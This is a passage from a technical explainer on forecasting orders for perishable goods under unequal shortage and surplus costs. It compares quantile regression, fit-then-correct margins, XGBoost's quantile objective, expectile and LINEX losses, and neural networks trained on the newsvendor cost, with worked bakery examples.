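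Fitting a model directly with the asymmetric loss finds both the Saturday margin and the margin for other days without extra work, provided the model has an input for Saturday and can use it. A forecaster can also find both by estimating a separate standard deviation for Saturdays, so the error comes from using a single margin for all days.

Errors like these are common. Fernández-Palacios and colleagues examined 153 products of a consumer goods company and found that the variance of the forecast error depended on forecast volume for 47.1% of them. A test rejected normality for 30.7%. To improve the correction, they chose a normal, logistic or beta distribution for each product's errors and let its spread change with the forecast. In a simulation of the following year, average inventory was 9.9% lower than under the company's own method, with no statistically significant fall in the share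 of demand served. The goods were storable and the errors were summed over four weeks, so the size of the gain may be different for fresh bread.

### When correcting the forecast is better

Fit-then-correct has an advantage when data are few and the errors really are normal. Take the simplest case, with n past days and no inputs. Direct fit orders the τ-quantile of the past demands. In large samples, the variance of that order is about

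[τ(1 − τ)/φ(z)²] × σ²/n.

Fit-then-correct orders the average of past demand plus z times its standard deviation. The variance of that order is about

(1 + z²/2) × σ²/n.

For normally distributed demand, the variance of the estimated order at τ = 0.75 is about 1.86σ²/n with direct fit and 1.23σ²/n with fit-then-correct. At τ = 0.95, the variances are about 4.5σ²/n and 2.35σ²/n. Direct fit is noisier because it depends mainly on how many days had demand above or below the order, while fit-then-correct uses the mean and standard deviation, which also reflect the size of each day's demand. The gap is larger at τ = 0.95 because only two or three days in 50 lie above the quantile.

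With 50 days of the running example's demand, the direct order would typically miss the best order by 3.9 loaves and the corrected order would miss it by 3.1. These misses add only about 0.47 and 0.31 to a daily cost of 25.4, because expected cost is nearly flat around its minimum. At τ = 0.95, the misses add about 1.8 and 1.0 to a daily cost of 41.3, so direct fit is weakest where unequal costs matter most. Ban and Rudin proposed the linear version of direct fit, and Liu and colleagues cite their 2019 study as showing that quantile regression helps only at target levels below 0.8 and needs much more data above that.

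If demand isn't normal, the corrected order estimates the wrong quantity, however much data there is. The choice is therefore between a noisier estimate of the right order and a steadier estimate of one that may be slightly wrong. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, analyzed this choice for a broad class of problems that includes the newsvendor. They compared methods by their regret, the expected cost above that of the best possible decision. The two-step method fits a distribution by maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the past data most probable, and then finds the best decision for that distribution. The integrated method uses the same family of distributions but picks the parameters that minimize the cost of the resulting decisions.

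If the assumed family of distributions contains the true one, the two-step method performs better in large samples, where its regret is no more likely than the integrated method's to exceed any given amount. If the family is wrong, the order reverses. *How should parameter estimation be tailored to the objective?* (Hansen and Dumitrescu, 2020) likewise found that an estimator built on a likelihood is asymptotically more efficient than one that optimizes the target criterion on past data.

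Every assumed distribution is at least slightly wrong, so the reversal, taken literally, would always favor the integrated method. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) removes this abrupt switch by measuring how wrong the model is. The two-step method is still better at avoiding large regrets when the model is nearly right, but the integrated method does better when the model is clearly wrong. Newsvendor experiments in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) are consistent with this. With mild misspecification, the two-step method had the lowest regret, followed by the integrated method and then by minimizing average past cost with no assumed distribution. When misspecification and sampling error were about equally important, the integrated method was best.

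The choice between fit-then-correct and quantile regression may make little difference to profit. Liu and colleagues simulated 20,000 series of quarterly demand with a mean of 500 and normal errors, and fitted the correct type of model by each method. With 40 observations and a critical ratio of 0.9, both methods lost 2.4% of the profit that a seller who knew demand in advance would make. A seller who knew the true model, but not future demand, still lost 2.1%. With 4,800 observations, fit-then-correct lost about a tenth of a percentage point less than quantile regression.

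The routes differed more in how often they met demand. With 40 observations and a target of 50%, quantile regression met all demand 50% of the time, while fit-then-correct did so 44% of the time. Fit-then-correct's margin for normal errors is zero at that target, so its shortfall must come from the mean forecast. Liu and colleagues suggest that estimated parameters tend to be too close to zero in small samples.

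They then drew the errors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails than the normal, while fit-then-correct still assumed normality. With a target of 30%, its orders met demand too rarely however long the history was; the calculated rate is about 24%. Direct fit converged to the target, but the difference in profit was again very small. Leaving the seasonal pattern out of the model hurt both routes about equally. More data did not help, and the asymmetric loss did not make up for the missing input.

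The same researchers tested both routes on nurse staffing at a British hospital, with nonlinear costs and a best service level of about 80%. With four simple models chosen in advance, direct fit covered demand on 75% to 85% of days, compared with 95% or more for fit-then-correct, and had lower average costs. When software selected the model best suited to fit-then-correct, the two routes had very similar costs. The results cover one hospital over 80 days, and sales of perishable goods need a separate test.

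### Fitting the forecast to inventory results

A company can also fit its forecast to business results and keep safety stock as a separate margin. Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow (2019), in *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning*, tried this with 229 household cleaning and personal hygiene products from a British manufacturer. They used exponential smoothing, which updates an estimate of average demand a little after each new week of sales. Its two parameters are the starting estimate and the size of the updates. They simulated the company's inventory over past weeks, including safety stock, with each candidate pair of parameters, then chose the pair whose service level came closest to the target.

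The resulting forecasts had up to 62% less bias on later data than forecasts fitted by squared error, but they were less accurate. The paper reports that accuracy fell by up to 9%, although its detailed results include a 15.7% increase in errors added up over a three-week lead time. Inventory performance still improved, with service levels closer to their targets and a better trade-off between stock held and sales lost.

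Instead of fitting under the newsvendor cost, Kourentzes and colleagues minimized the gap between actual and target service. They took the target as given and left the safety stock to account for unequal costs, so the forecast didn't need to run high, and it came out less biased. The products also keep from week to week, so a surplus reduces the next order instead of going to waste. For a seller whose ordering system already adds a safety margin, this may be a better use of cost information than an asymmetric loss, but the forecast still depends on the ordering policy. Kourentzes and colleagues note that changing the service target or the assumption about lost sales would change the forecasts, so finance would still need its own forecast.

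## The corner at zero error and its effect on model fitting

A seller who chooses direct fit has to minimize the newsvendor cost, which has a sharp corner where the forecast error is zero. Most fitting software follows the slope of the cost downhill, but there is no single slope at the corner. Researchers often give this as a reason to replace the newsvendor cost with a smoother function. Whether it is a good reason depends on what information about the cost the fitting method requires.

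### The slope on either side

On a single day with demand D, the cost has slope −c_u when the order q is below D and slope c_o when q is above it. At q = D, where the error u is zero, the slope jumps, from −3 to 1 in the running example. The cost has no derivative there because a derivative requires the same slope on both sides.

For a convex function, a subgradient can take the derivative's place. It is the slope of any line that touches the function at a point without rising above it anywhere. If C(q) is the cost, g is a subgradient at q when

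C(q′) ≥ C(q) + g × (q′ − q) for every order q′.

A subgradient of the cost at a point is the slope of a line that touches the graph there and never rises above it. Away from the corner, there is only one such line, and its slope is the ordinary derivative. At the corner, the line can have any slope between those of the graph's two arms, so every number from −c_u to c_o is a subgradient. An order minimizes a convex cost exactly when zero is a subgradient at that order, because the graph then never falls below the horizontal line through that point.

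### A cost with five corners

Suppose demand on five days was 80, 95, 100, 110 and 140 loaves, with c_u = 3 and c_o = 1. Each day's cost has a corner where the order equals that day's demand, so the total cost is piecewise linear. Its slope is −15 for orders below 80 and rises by c_u + c_o = 4 at each corner.

| Order | Total cost | Slope just above this order |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 375 | −11 |
| 95 | 210 | −7 |
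| 100 | 175 | −3 |
| 110 | 145 | 1 |
| 140 | 175 | 5 |

The total is lowest, at 145, when the shop orders 110. At that order, three days have a surplus and contribute a slope of 1 each, while the busiest day has a shortage and contributes −3, so these four slopes sum to zero. The day with demand of exactly 110 can contribute any slope from −3 to 1. That range includes zero, which proves that 110 is the best order. At an order of 100, the subgradients of the total run from −7 to −3, all negative, so the shop should order more.

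None of the straight pieces is flat, and the slope of the average daily cost is always at least 0.2 in absolute value. Fitting software often stops when the slope is close to zero, a rule that Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues list as typical. A strict version of that rule would never stop the search here.

The expected cost behaves differently. Its slope, c_o F(q) − c_u (1 − F(q)), changes without jumps when demand has a density, meaning a smooth curve f such as the bell curve that spreads probability over all values. The second derivative is then

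(c_u + c_o) f(q),

which is about 0.064 at the running example's best order of 113.5. Each possible demand puts its corner in a different place, and averaging over them rounds the graph off. A long sales history comes close to this. With 1,000 days of distinct demands, the average cost has 1,000 corners, but the slope jumps by only 0.004 at each. Corners remain in the expected cost when demand comes in whole units. For the Christmas ornaments, the slope jumps from −7 to 5 at an order of 7.

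### Does the corner stop back-propagation?

Neural networks learn by back-propagation, which works backwards from the loss to find how each parameter affects it. Zhang and Gao (2017), in *Assessing the Performance of Deep Learning Algorithms for Newsvendor Problem*, take up the objection that the missing derivative makes this unfeasible. For one day and one parameter w, the calculation is

slope of cost in w = (slope of cost in q) × (slope of q in w).

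When the chain rule is used to compute the gradient for model fitting, the corner affects only the derivative of the cost with respect to the order. This derivative is −c_u when the order is too low and c_o when it is too high, and it is undefined only when the order exactly equals demand.

Zhang and Gao reply that such ties are rare in real data. They also point out that the newsvendor cost consists of two rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU is the function max(z, 0), which has the same kind of corner at zero. ReLUs are standard in modern neural networks, which learn despite the corner.

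A tie between forecast and demand does little harm when it happens, because the software can use any subgradient there. Zhang and Gao give two formulas for the slope, which yield the valid values −c_u and 0 at a tie. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues use c_o, which is also valid.

Computers round numbers, which makes ties more likely than in exact arithmetic. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (2021) examines exact zeros at the ReLUs inside networks and identifies numerical precision as their main cause. It notes that popular deep-learning software uses 32-bit numbers by default. Near 110 loaves, a 32-bit format has about 131,000 distinct values per loaf, so an order will seldom be exactly a whole number. A common 16-bit format has only 16, so a forecaster who uses it to save memory should expect ties.

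Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues provide the best evidence that the corner doesn't block training. They trained networks on the unsmoothed cost with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from a small batch of days at each step. They also trained networks on the squared cost, partly because it is smooth. On a retailer's data from 24 departments, these networks had newsvendor costs 13% higher on average than those trained on the unsmoothed cost. The comparison shows that a network can learn well with the corner in place. It doesn't isolate the corner's effect, because squaring the cost also changes which order is best.

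The argument that ties are rare applies to the search but not always to its end point. A linear model fitted to the newsvendor cost has a best solution that passes exactly through at least as many observations as it has coefficients, provided none of its inputs is redundant. The five-day model has one coefficient and passes through the day with demand of 110. A model with an intercept and a coefficient for temperature would pass through at least two days. These ties are also why Koenker's bounds on the share of days below the fitted value leave a gap of p/n. The cost has no derivative at such a solution, so the forecaster has to check that zero is a subgradient.

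### Steps that overshoot

The slope of the newsvendor cost does not depend on the size of an error, so it need not shrink as the order approaches its target. The slope of squared error does shrink, and steps proportional to it shrink too. For example, the five demands have a mean of 105, so the slope of their average squared error at an order of q is 2(q − 105). If each step is 0.1 times the slope, it reduces the remaining distance to 105 by a fifth.

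To fit the same five days under the newsvendor cost, we start from 105 and repeatedly move the order downhill by 10 times the slope of the average cost. That slope is −0.6 between 100 and 110 and 0.2 between 110 and 140, so the order goes to 111, then 109, 115, 113 and back to 111, and repeats this cycle forever. A smaller step size narrows the cycle but slows the search. At 0.01 times the slope, each step between 100 and 110 is 0.006 loaves, so crossing that range takes about 1,700 steps.

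The usual remedy is to start with large steps and shrink them gradually. If they shrink too quickly, the search can stall before it reaches the minimum. Step sizes of 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on work because their sum grows without limit, whereas step sizes that start at 10 and halve each time add up to only 20.

Smoothing the cost would not remove the need for smaller steps when training most neural networks. Each step uses a different batch of days, so the slope varies between steps even at the best order, as it does under squared error. With large batches, the average newsvendor cost is also nearly smooth, so its slope shrinks near the best order. Overshooting is therefore mainly a problem for small samples and fixed steps, and forecasters can already address it easily by reducing the step size during training.

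### No curvature

The lack of a useful second derivative is harder to work around. The second derivative measures curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes, and some methods use it to decide how far to move. Newton's method moves by

−(slope)/(second derivative).

For squared error on one day, the slope is 2(q − D) and the second derivative is 2, so Newton's method, which divides the slope by the second derivative, reaches D in a single step. The newsvendor cost is straight on both sides of the corner, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, and Newton's method would divide by zero.

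Other methods, including the L-BFGS method Zhang and Gao used, estimate the curvature from how the slope changes between steps. The slope is constant along a straight piece and changes suddenly across a corner. L-BFGS can still work, because an average over many days has many small corners that together resemble a curve. But Zhang and Gao found that their forecasts barely varied when c_o was 1, so they set it to 1.5 and scaled c_u to match. Since only the ratio of the costs should matter, this sensitivity must come from the fitting procedure, which included a penalty on large parameters.

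### XGBoost's leaf-weight formula

Curvature matters most in XGBoost, a popular library for forecasting from tables of data. It builds a forecast by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts the days into groups, called leaves, by their inputs, such as whether the day is a Saturday. It then adds the same correction w to the forecast for every day in a leaf.

Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, calculate w by approximating the loss with a parabola. Let g_i be the slope of day i's loss at the current forecast, and h_i its second derivative. The approximate change in loss for the leaf, including a penalty λ on large corrections, is

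Σ (g_i w + ½ h_i w²) + ½ λw².

Setting the slope in w to zero gives the leaf weight:

w = −Σ g_i / (Σ h_i + λ).

When the loss is half the squared error, g_i is −u_i and h_i is 1. If λ is also zero, w is the average error in the leaf, which is the correction we want.

With the newsvendor cost, every h_i is zero, so the correction w is −Σ g_i/λ. Suppose a leaf contains the five days and the current forecast is 100. If a tie counts as an over-forecast, the slopes are 1, 1, 1, −3 and −3, which sum to −3. With λ at its default of 1, the correction is 3 loaves. If the leaf had 500 days in the same proportions, the correction would be 300 loaves, though the right correction would still be 10.

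XGBoost's default settings would prevent the tree from splitting at all if the second derivatives were all zero. According to the documentation, the second derivatives in each new leaf must add up to at least 1 by default, a minimum set by `min_child_weight`.

### What the built-in quantile objective does

XGBoost's option for fitting quantiles, `reg:quantileerror`, uses the pinball loss and replaces the missing second derivative with a constant. A test in its source code, *test_quantile_obj.cc*, uses a level of 0.6, with forecasts of 1, 2 and 3 and outcomes of 3, 2 and 1. The expected slopes are −0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, so XGBoost treats the tie in the middle case as an over-forecast. The second derivative is 1 in all three cases, or the day's weight if the user supplies one.

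Using a constant second derivative makes the formula usable, but its corrections are very small. For the five days at τ = 0.75, the pinball slopes add up to −0.75, so the correction is 0.75/(5 + 1) = 0.125 loaves. It could never exceed 0.75 units, whether the shop sells five cakes a day or 5,000 loaves. This is because, as Nespoli and Medici (2020) explain in *Multivariate Boosted Trees and Applications to Forecasting and Control*, each leaf fits the average of a yes-or-no variable that records which side of the forecast the outcome fell on.

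XGBoost gets around this by first building the tree, then replacing each leaf's value with a quantile of the errors in that leaf (*adaptive.cc*, 2022). Errors here are demand minus the current forecast, so for the five days they are −20, −5, 0, 10 and 40. Their 0.75-quantile is 10, which is the correction needed. By default, XGBoost applies 0.3 of this correction, and later trees supply the rest. Nespoli and Medici describe the same replacement of leaf values in LightGBM, another library.

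XGBoost's quantile function interpolates between observed values, which can raise costs when a leaf is small. In its test file, the expected quantiles for the outcomes 0 to 9 are 5.6 at a level of 0.6 and 7.8 at 0.8. By the same rule, the correction for the five days would be 25, halfway between the two largest errors, instead of 10. The resulting order of 125 has a total cost of 160, about 10% above the minimum. The difference would vanish with 500 days in the same proportions, so a forecaster working at a high τ should set a minimum leaf size well above the default.

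Refitting the leaves does not change how the tree chooses its splits. Chen and Guestrin score a leaf by

(Σ g_i)² / (Σ h_i + λ)

and choose the split that raises the total score most. Suppose demand exceeds the forecast by 1 loaf every Friday and by 40 every Saturday. At τ = 0.75, all these days have a slope of −0.75, so separating Fridays from Saturdays gains nothing. If they share a leaf in equal numbers, the refitted value is 40, and XGBoost adds 0.3 of it, or 12 loaves. Friday's forecast is now 11 too high and Saturday's is 28 too low, so the next tree can separate them. The constant second derivative can therefore cost extra trees without preventing a good fit.

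Yao and Franklin (2026), in *Convolution Smoothed Quantile Regression for XGBoost*, call XGBoost's built-in objective effectively first-order because its constant second derivative carries no information about curvature. They compared it with several smoothed losses on air pollution data from 53 sites in northern California. The built-in objective had an average pinball loss over many quantile levels, their main score, of 1.18, slightly better than the best smoothed loss at 1.20. It also performed slightly better in a simulation.

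Smoothing did reduce quantile crossing, where the forecast for a lower quantile exceeds the forecast for a higher one. In the pollution data, crossing occurred in 22% of cases with the built-in objective and 2% with the best-scoring smoothed loss. This improvement matters to a forecaster who needs the whole distribution, but not to a seller who needs only the τ-quantile and so has no second forecast for it to cross. Sluijterman and colleagues also criticize the package's approach for requiring a separate model for each quantile, but that matters little to a seller who needs only one.

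A smooth loss can still fail in XGBoost if its second derivative is tiny. In *Poor out-of-sample accuracy with reg:absoluteerror*, a discussion on XGBoost's website, a user reports fitting a smooth version of absolute error. The average absolute error fell from over 33 to 0.9 when `min_child_weight` was changed from its default of 1 to zero. Sluijterman and colleagues also recommend zero for their own smooth loss. The discussion led to the leaf-refitting method, which the developers did not implement for every way of building trees, so users may need to check that their settings support it.

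### An exact solution for linear models

If the order is a linear function of the inputs, the forecaster can remove the corner without approximating anything. Give each day i a shortage s_i and a surplus r_i, and let the solver choose them together with the model's coefficients:

minimize Σ (c_u s_i + c_o r_i)

subject to s_i ≥ d_i − q(x_i), r_i ≥ q(x_i) − d_i, s_i ≥ 0 and r_i ≥ 0.

Both costs are positive, so the solver makes s_i and r_i as small as the constraints allow. They then equal max(d_i − q(x_i), 0) and max(q(x_i) − d_i, 0), and the objective equals the total newsvendor cost. Every expression is linear in the unknowns, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. For the five days, the solver would return q = 110, with a shortage of 30 on the busiest day and surpluses of 30, 15 and 10 on the three quietest. The total cost would be 90 + 55 = 145.

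The linear program also explains why linear models can match demand exactly on some days. Its constraints define a region with flat sides, and if the inputs are not redundant, at least one best solution lies at a vertex. Enough constraints hold with equality there that the model has zero error on at least as many days as it has coefficients.

Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues present a similar formulation of a linear newsvendor model that Rudin and Vahn proposed in 2013. Adding a penalty on the absolute values of the coefficients keeps the problem a linear program, while adding a squared penalty makes it a quadratic program, which standard solvers can also solve exactly.

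### Which methods need smoothing

A seller who wants to order the same quantity every day only has to sort past demand and read off the τ-quantile. Linear programming can fit a linear model, and subgradient descent with shrinking steps can train a neural network. None of these methods needs a smooth loss, and neither do boosted trees if the software refits each leaf to a quantile.

Smoothing is useful for methods that depend on the second derivative and have no such workaround, including Newton's method and XGBoost with a user-written loss that relies on the leaf-weight formula. L-BFGS is a borderline case because it can run on the unsmoothed cost but may be unreliable. For XGBoost, the smoothed loss also needs enough curvature at the errors that occur in the data. If daily errors are around 20 loaves, rounding off the corner within half a loaf of zero leaves almost every day with a second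 derivative at or near zero.

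## Squared and exponential losses that change the forecast

A forecaster whose software needs a second derivative can choose between two well-known smooth losses, the square of the newsvendor cost and LINEX. LINEX, short for "linear-exponential", rises exponentially for errors in one direction and almost linearly for errors in the other. Neither loss has a corner at zero error, but the forecast that minimizes expected loss is usually no longer the τ-quantile, and more data will not correct that.

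### Squaring the newsvendor cost

On any given day, either the shortage or the surplus is zero. Squaring the newsvendor cost therefore squares each part separately:

c_u² × max(u, 0)² + c_o² × max(−u, 0)².

As q grows, the expected value of this loss has the slope

2c_o² E[max(q − D, 0)] − 2c_u² E[max(D − q, 0)],

which is zero when

c_u² × expected shortage = c_o² × expected surplus.

The order that minimizes the newsvendor cost makes c_u times the probability of a shortage equal to c_o times the probability of a surplus. Squaring the cost replaces the probabilities in this condition with the average amounts of shortage and surplus, and replaces c_u and c_o with their squares.

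The order that satisfies the new condition is an expectile. For a level α between 0 and 1, the α-expectile minimizes squared error with a weight of α on under-forecasts and 1 − α on over-forecasts. At α = 1/2 it is the mean. The squared newsvendor cost is minimized by the expectile at level c_u²/(c_u² + c_o²), which is 9/10 for the loaves, compared with a τ of 3/4.

Powell and Newey (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, proposed this kind of regression as an alternative to quantile regression that has similar properties but is much simpler to compute. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018), a study of call center arrivals, uses a broader family of losses proportional to |u|^ρ, with one weight for each direction of error. If the weights are held fixed, the forecast that minimizes expected loss is a quantile when ρ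 = 1 and an expectile when ρ = 2.

On past data, an expectile is a weighted average. Take the five days with demand of 80, 95, 100, 110 and 125 loaves. Days above the fitted order get a weight of 9 and the others a weight of 1. If only the busiest day is above it, the order is

(80 + 95 + 100 + 110 + 9 × 125)/13 = 116.2,

which is indeed between 110 and 125. Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve (2023), in *An expectile computation cookbook*, give the general rule for finding which days lie above the expectile, so that a computer can calculate it exactly.

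The smooth loss makes fitting easier. Newton's method cannot use the newsvendor cost, but with the smooth loss it starts from the mean of 102 and moves to 113.8, then to 116.2 on the second step. However, ordering 116.2 would have cost the shop 21.2 a day, while ordering the 0.75-quantile, 110, would have cost 20.

### How far off the order is

In the running example, where demand is normally distributed, the squared cost raises the order from 113.5 loaves to about 117.2. The shop then meets all demand on 81% of days instead of 75%, and its expected daily cost rises 1.7%, from 25.4 to 25.8.

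The order is this close because the two effects of squaring partly cancel. Squaring the weights raises the order, but using amounts instead of probabilities lowers it, so squared error with weights of 3 and 1 would lead to an order of only 108.7.

For uniform demand, the two effects cancel exactly. Suppose demand is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, measured in hundreds of loaves. The expected shortage is (1 − q)²/2 and the expected surplus is q²/2, so the condition for the best forecast becomes

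c_u² (1 − q)² = c_o² q².

Taking square roots gives c_u(1 − q) = c_o q, so q = τ. The closed formula for uniform expectiles in *Expectiles In Risk Averse Stochastic Programming and Dynamic Optimization* (2023) gives the same result, with a 0.9-expectile of 0.75.

Exponential demand is much less forgiving. Most days are quiet and a few are very busy, as with some slow-selling products. If mean demand is 1, the probability that demand exceeds q is e^(−q). The expected shortage is also e^(−q), and the expected surplus is q − 1 + e^(−q). With costs of 3 and 1, the expected newsvendor cost is

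q − 1 + 4e^(−q).

It is lowest at q = ln 4, about 1.386, where the cost is also 1.386. The squared cost instead requires

9e^(−q) = q − 1 + e^(−q),

so q is about 2.04 and the newsvendor cost is about 1.56. Ordering the mean would cost 4/e, or about 1.47. A seller who squared the cost to account for unequal costs would do worse than one who ignored them.

Using c_u and c_o as the weights, instead of their squares, nearly removes the problem. The condition becomes 3e^(−q) = q − 1 + e^(−q), which gives an order of about 1.46 that costs only 0.2% more than the best one. The table gives the order under each loss, with the increase in expected newsvendor cost over the best order in parentheses.

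| Demand | Best order | Squared newsvendor cost | Squared error with weights 3 and 1 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 (0%) | 0.63 (7%) | 0.50 (33%) |
| Normal, mean 100, standard deviation 20 | 113.5 | 117.2 (1.7%) | 108.7 (3.0%) | 100 (26%) |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.386 | 2.04 (13%) | 1.46 (0.2%) | 1.00 (6%) |

Neither set of weights is always better. For one distribution, weights of c_u and c_o are exactly right at every cost ratio because its expectiles and quantiles coincide. *Dual Representation of Expectile based Expected Shortfall and Its Properties* (2019) names this distribution after Koenker.

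The errors grow as the costs become more unequal. At a cost ratio of 9 to 1, using the squared cost raises the seller's expected cost by about 6% for normal demand and 21% for exponential demand.

A forecaster could instead try several levels for the expectile and keep the one with the lowest newsvendor cost on held-out data. The expectile equals the 0.75-quantile at a level of 0.90 for uniform demand, 0.85 for normal demand and 0.72 for exponential demand. One level will therefore work for a range of products only if their demand distributions have similar shapes.

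### Steadier estimates, but more trouble from unusual days

Expectiles have one statistical advantage over quantiles. They take account of how far outcomes exceed the forecast, while quantiles depend only on how often they do (*Expectile regression averaging method for probabilistic forecasting of electricity prices*, 2024). *An Efficient Hybrid Approach of Quantile and Expectile Regression* (2025) also states that expectiles make better use of the data.

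For normal demand and n past days, the 0.9-expectile has a large-sample variance of about 1.51σ²/n, compared with 1.86σ²/n for direct fit at τ = 0.75 and 1.23σ²/n for fit-then-correct. But the expectile is 3.7 loaves too high in the running example. By these formulas, having a lower variance than direct fit would make up for that error only with fewer than about ten days of data, which is too few for the formulas to be reliable.

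Uniform demand favors the squared cost. Minimizing the expected squared cost then gives the optimal order quantity, and the estimate has exactly a third of the variance of one obtained by minimizing the newsvendor cost directly, whatever the underage and overage costs are.

Because expectiles depend on the size of each error, they are sensitive to unusual days. *Expectile Asymptotics* (2015) notes that expectiles are less robust than quantiles because they exist only if demand has a finite mean. If demand on the busiest of the five days had been 225 loaves instead of 125, the order under the squared cost would have risen from 116 to 185.

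### The LINEX loss

The economist Hal Varian introduced LINEX in the mid-1970s in work on assessing property values. Written for the error u = D − q, it is

exp(au) − au − 1.

LINEX loss grows exponentially with shortages if a is positive and with surpluses if a is negative. *Decisions, decisions, decisions in an uncertain environment* (2022) points out that LINEX has derivatives of every order, unlike the quantile loss. When a is close to zero, exp(au) is about 1 + au + a²u²/2, so LINEX is nearly proportional to squared error and the best forecast is close to the mean.

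To find the best forecast in general, write the expected loss as

exp(−aq) E[exp(aD)] − a(E[D] − q) − 1.

Its slope in q is a − a exp(−aq) E[exp(aD)]. Setting this to zero gives

q = (1/a) ln E[exp(aD)].

If demand is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then E[exp(aD)] = exp(aμ + a²σ²/2), and the best forecast is

q = μ + aσ²/2.

Christoffersen and Diebold derive both this forecast and the one for linear costs, μ + zσ, where z is the standard normal τ-quantile. The LINEX margin grows with the variance, but the seller needs a margin that grows with the standard deviation, so the two margins are equal only if a = 2z/σ, which is about 0.0674 in the running example.

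That value of a gives the wrong margin when the uncertainty changes. If Saturday's demand had a standard deviation of 40 loaves, LINEX with the same a would add 54 loaves to the mean, when the right margin is 27. The expected cost would be 60.5, compared with 50.8 for the best order and 63.8 for ordering the mean. The forecaster could use a different a for each level of uncertainty, but would need to estimate σ to do so, and could use that estimate to add zσ to the mean directly.

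LINEX does not include the two costs, so the forecaster has to choose its parameter *a* another way. *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (2024) lists expert judgment, grid search and values that seem reasonable for the application, and describes the choice as still under discussion. Tsionas, in *Linex and double-linex regression for parameter estimation and forecasting*, shows how to estimate *a* from the data by treating LINEX as a description of the error distribution. This would not help a bakery, because the distribution of its forecast errors contains no information about the price of bread.

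### Why large errors make LINEX unstable

With *a* = 0.0674, a shortage of 20 loaves has a LINEX loss of 1.5 and a shortage of 100 has a loss of about 840. The larger shortage costs the shop five times as much but counts about 560 times as much in the fit. The loss is also sensitive to *a*. In an example from *A bayesian wavelet shrinkage rule under LINEX loss function* (2023), raising *a* from 0.8 to 1 increases the loss for an error of four units from 20.33 to 49.59.

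The table shows this effect in the five-day example. It compares the order fitted to the original data with the order fitted after the busiest day's demand rises from 125 to 225.

| Loss | Busiest day 125 | Busiest day 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor cost | 110 | 110 |
| Squared error | 102 | 122 |
| Squared error with weights 3 and 1 | 109 | 151 |
| Squared newsvendor cost | 116 | 185 |
| LINEX, a = 0.0674 | 109 | 201 |

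LINEX does slightly better than the squared newsvendor cost on the original data. After one exceptional day, however, the shop would bake about 200 loaves every day if it followed the LINEX forecast.

For exponential demand, the best LINEX forecast may not exist. With mean demand of 1, E[exp(aD)] is 1/(1 − a) if a is below 1 and infinite otherwise. By coincidence, a = 0.5 gives exactly the right order when each unit short costs 3 and each unit left over costs 1. But the standard deviation is also 1, so the rule for normal demand would set a to about 1.35, which makes the expected loss infinite for every order. Software would still calculate a forecast from past data, but that forecast would tend to rise without limit as the record grew and included days with higher demand.

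Fitting can also fail for numerical reasons. In the running example, LINEX has almost no curvature when a trial order is 100 loaves too high. Newton's method divides by that curvature, so it would lower the order by more than 12,000 loaves. If a forecaster sets a to 1 and measures demand in loaves, a shortage of 89 loaves produces a loss too large for a 32-bit floating-point number. Rescaling demand prevents the overflow, but a few large shortages may still dominate the fit.

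Tsionas met some of these difficulties when fitting LINEX regressions to data on firms' management practices and output. The calculation did not converge for negative values of a. For positive values, the estimated effect of management changed little, from 0.059 at a = 0.1 to 0.072 at a = 5, but its standard error rose from 0.008 to 0.055. One would expect this increase if a few observations had most of the weight at high values of a.

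LINEX may suit problems where the damage grows very quickly with the error. *Focused Information Criteria* (2026) gives the example of forecasting high water levels before a flood. Squared terms belong in the loss if the seller's costs are quadratic, as in a test problem in *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making* (2025). Neither loss matches the shop's costs if they are constant per loaf.

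### Neural networks trained on the squared cost

Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues found that squaring the newsvendor cost sometimes led to better solutions. Their main test used 13,170 demand records from a retailer's 24 departments in 1997 and 1998. The neural networks took the department, weekday and month as inputs. The researchers used three quarters of the records for training and validation and the rest for testing, and repeated this for 100 settings of the two costs.

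Every method was scored by the newsvendor cost, which is the right test. The network trained on the unsquared cost was the cheapest method at every cost ratio. Two versions of fit-then-correct, which used a neural network to forecast demand and then added a margin based on normally distributed errors, cost 4% and 8% more than that network on average, and the network trained on the squared cost was 13% more expensive. On these data, forecasting demand and adding a margin was a cheaper way to avoid the corner in the newsvendor cost than squaring it.

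Part of the 13% may come from poor tuning. The slope of the newsvendor cost has magnitude c_u for any shortage, while the slope of the squared cost has magnitude 2c_u² times the shortage. With c_u = 9 and a shortage of 20 units, these are 9 and 3,240. A step size that works at one cost ratio can therefore be far too large at another.

Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues therefore tested the squared cost again. For each whole-number cost ratio from 3 to 9, they tried 702 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best test result. The squared-cost network improved but still had higher costs than the other network, whose settings came from a search over 100 candidates. Selecting settings on the test data favored the squared cost, which makes its worse result more convincing.

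It is less clear which weights the squared-cost network really used. The paper defines the loss with squared costs, but its formula for the slope contains c_u and c_o only to the first power. The results of a small example match that formula. The network learned from two weeks of demand, in which the Thursdays had demand of 4 and 14, and the costs were 10 and 1. Weights of 10 and 1 give

(10 × 14 + 4)/11 = 13.1,

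which is exactly the network's order for the next Thursday. Weights of 100 and 1 would give 13.9. The orders for the other days also fit the first-power weights, except Saturday's. That order, 10.2, is higher than the demand printed for either Saturday, 2 and 10, so the table may contain a misprint.

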